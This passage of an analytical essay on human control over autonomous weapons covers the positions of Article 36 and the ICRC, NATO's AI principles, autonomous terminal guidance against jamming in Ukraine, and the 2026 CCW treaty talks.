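Campaigners want control closer to the attack. Article 36, the British group that brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, asked for such control over "individual attacks". Richard Moyes, one of its directors, later explained that the law requires people to make judgments about each attack, so it matters how much one "attack" can cover. If it can cover a wide area and a long period, a commander could satisfy the law with a single judgment at the start and know little about the strikes that follow.

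Ekelhof's example of a pilot shows that the person who fires need not see the target, but it doesn't show that approval in advance is enough for every weapon. The planners in her example chose a fixed target, and the bomb lands soon after release, so their information has little time to go out of date. If the same planners approved, with the same care, a weapon that loiters for hours while civilians move through the area, their information would have much more time to go out of date.

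The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. In 2021 the ICRC recommended limits on how long, how widely and at what scale an autonomous weapon may operate. Planners can set these limits in advance, and the limits keep their judgment from becoming outdated. For the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, a key component of meaningful human control is an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in the context where it is used. People can gain part of that understanding in advance if the context does not change too much.

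The experts' 2026 report leaves the question of timing open. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September the phrase was "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer modifies "control". In another United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey's delegate went further, stating for the record that the wording did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised.

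Turkey's reading is close to Roorda's, and so is in den Bosch's explanation that the personnel "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" may pick out a group of targets. But that phrase goes back further than Roorda or Ekelhof, to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which places the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack.

### NATO's policy after 2015

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first strategy on artificial intelligence in October 2021. It set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Under the governability principle, AI applications should allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", and people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An implementation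 plan for autonomy followed in October 2022. A revised AI strategy in July 2024 kept the six principles and gave more attention to generative AI and testing.

All this is compatible with the book, and with most of what Western officials had written on the subject. The word "appropriate" in NATO's principle, like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", lets allies with different policies agree while each decides how much human involvement a given weapon needs. The power to deactivate a system is more definite, but it requires a working communications link, which an armed force may not have when it most wants autonomy.

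Williams's main recommendation, to speak of systems with autonomous functions, did not take hold even at NATO, which published the book. NATO's terminology database, where one would expect any influence on the alliance's thinking to show, applies "autonomous" to a whole system. It defines such a system as one that decides and acts towards goals within set limits and may take an unpredictable course to reach them. The unpredictability recalls Williams's distinction between automatic and autonomous processes, though engineers had drawn similar distinctions before him.

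### Jamming in Ukraine

"Autonomous Systems" predicted that the loss of communications and the need for speed would push armed forces towards autonomy. The war in Ukraine has tested the prediction about communications on a large scale.

A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its camera feed and steering over a radio link. Jammers can cut the link, and the signal often weakens as the drone drops towards its target. Ukrainian developers responded with software that steers the drone over the last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone's computer follows it from image to image and completes the attack even if the link fails.

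In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would reduce the average number of drones used per hit from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and pilots' skill and the strength of jamming vary widely. But even a much smaller gain would give commanders a strong reason to buy the software.

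So the prediction about communications was right, with two qualifications. First, these drones took over only the steering. A person still picked the target, so under the US definition such a drone is semi-autonomous, like a homing missile. Second, armies also found a way around jamming that didn't need autonomy. From 2024 Russian units, and then Ukrainian ones, flew drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The pilot keeps full control and a clear picture, and can call off the attack until the last moment. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, yet both armies used such drones in large numbers.

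These pilots were losing their signal, not running out of time to react, so the case offers little evidence about speed. Speed matters more in missile defence, where armed forces already relied on supervised systems before 2015. The 2023 US directive extended the ordinary approval route to supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

Armed forces may automate target selection next. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* referred to growing reports that armed forces were already deploying weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

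### Treaty talks up to the November 2026 review conference

The CCW's experts produced an early set of guiding principles in 2018, and states endorsed eleven in 2019. Under these principles, the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and the interaction between human and machine may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. The last point is compatible with Roorda's view, but also with most others. In 2021 delegations were still making proposals that ranged from a binding treaty to no new measures, and they could not agree on conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

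States frustrated with the CCW took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the secretary-general to gather states' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. The United States supported both resolutions but opposed the next one in 2025. None of the three resolutions binds states or defines how much human control a weapon needs.

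In November 2023, the CCW gave its experts a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). In den Bosch called this wording a "carefully crafted formula" when he briefed the New York consultations (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). It let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text.

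After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report, officially on 4 September 2026, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". They include the definition, prohibitions drawn from the law of armed conflict, the requirement for control and human judgment, and measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had forced late changes and had important paragraphs deleted, but still wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiations. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

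It is also uncertain how much difference the elements would make if they became binding. Under the December 2025 draft, states were to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, apart from the few they need for training and countermeasures. A state that carries out Article 36 reviews properly should already reject any weapon it could never use lawfully. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations.

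The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Around 100 of the 128 member states wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026)). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. The week began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

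The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the work should take two years and establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows under regulation (AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting", alongside a much gloomier press report. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

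The ministry has a point, since the 2023 mandate asked only for elements and the new one asks for an instrument. But the states that removed "negotiate" can also block the result, and the mandate does not specify whether the instrument will be binding. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW without the states that object, as they did for cluster munitions. If they stay in the CCW and the instrument is voluntary, it will somewhat resemble the codes of conduct that Crootof preferred in 2015, though Russia's objection to a treaty is that existing law is sufficient.
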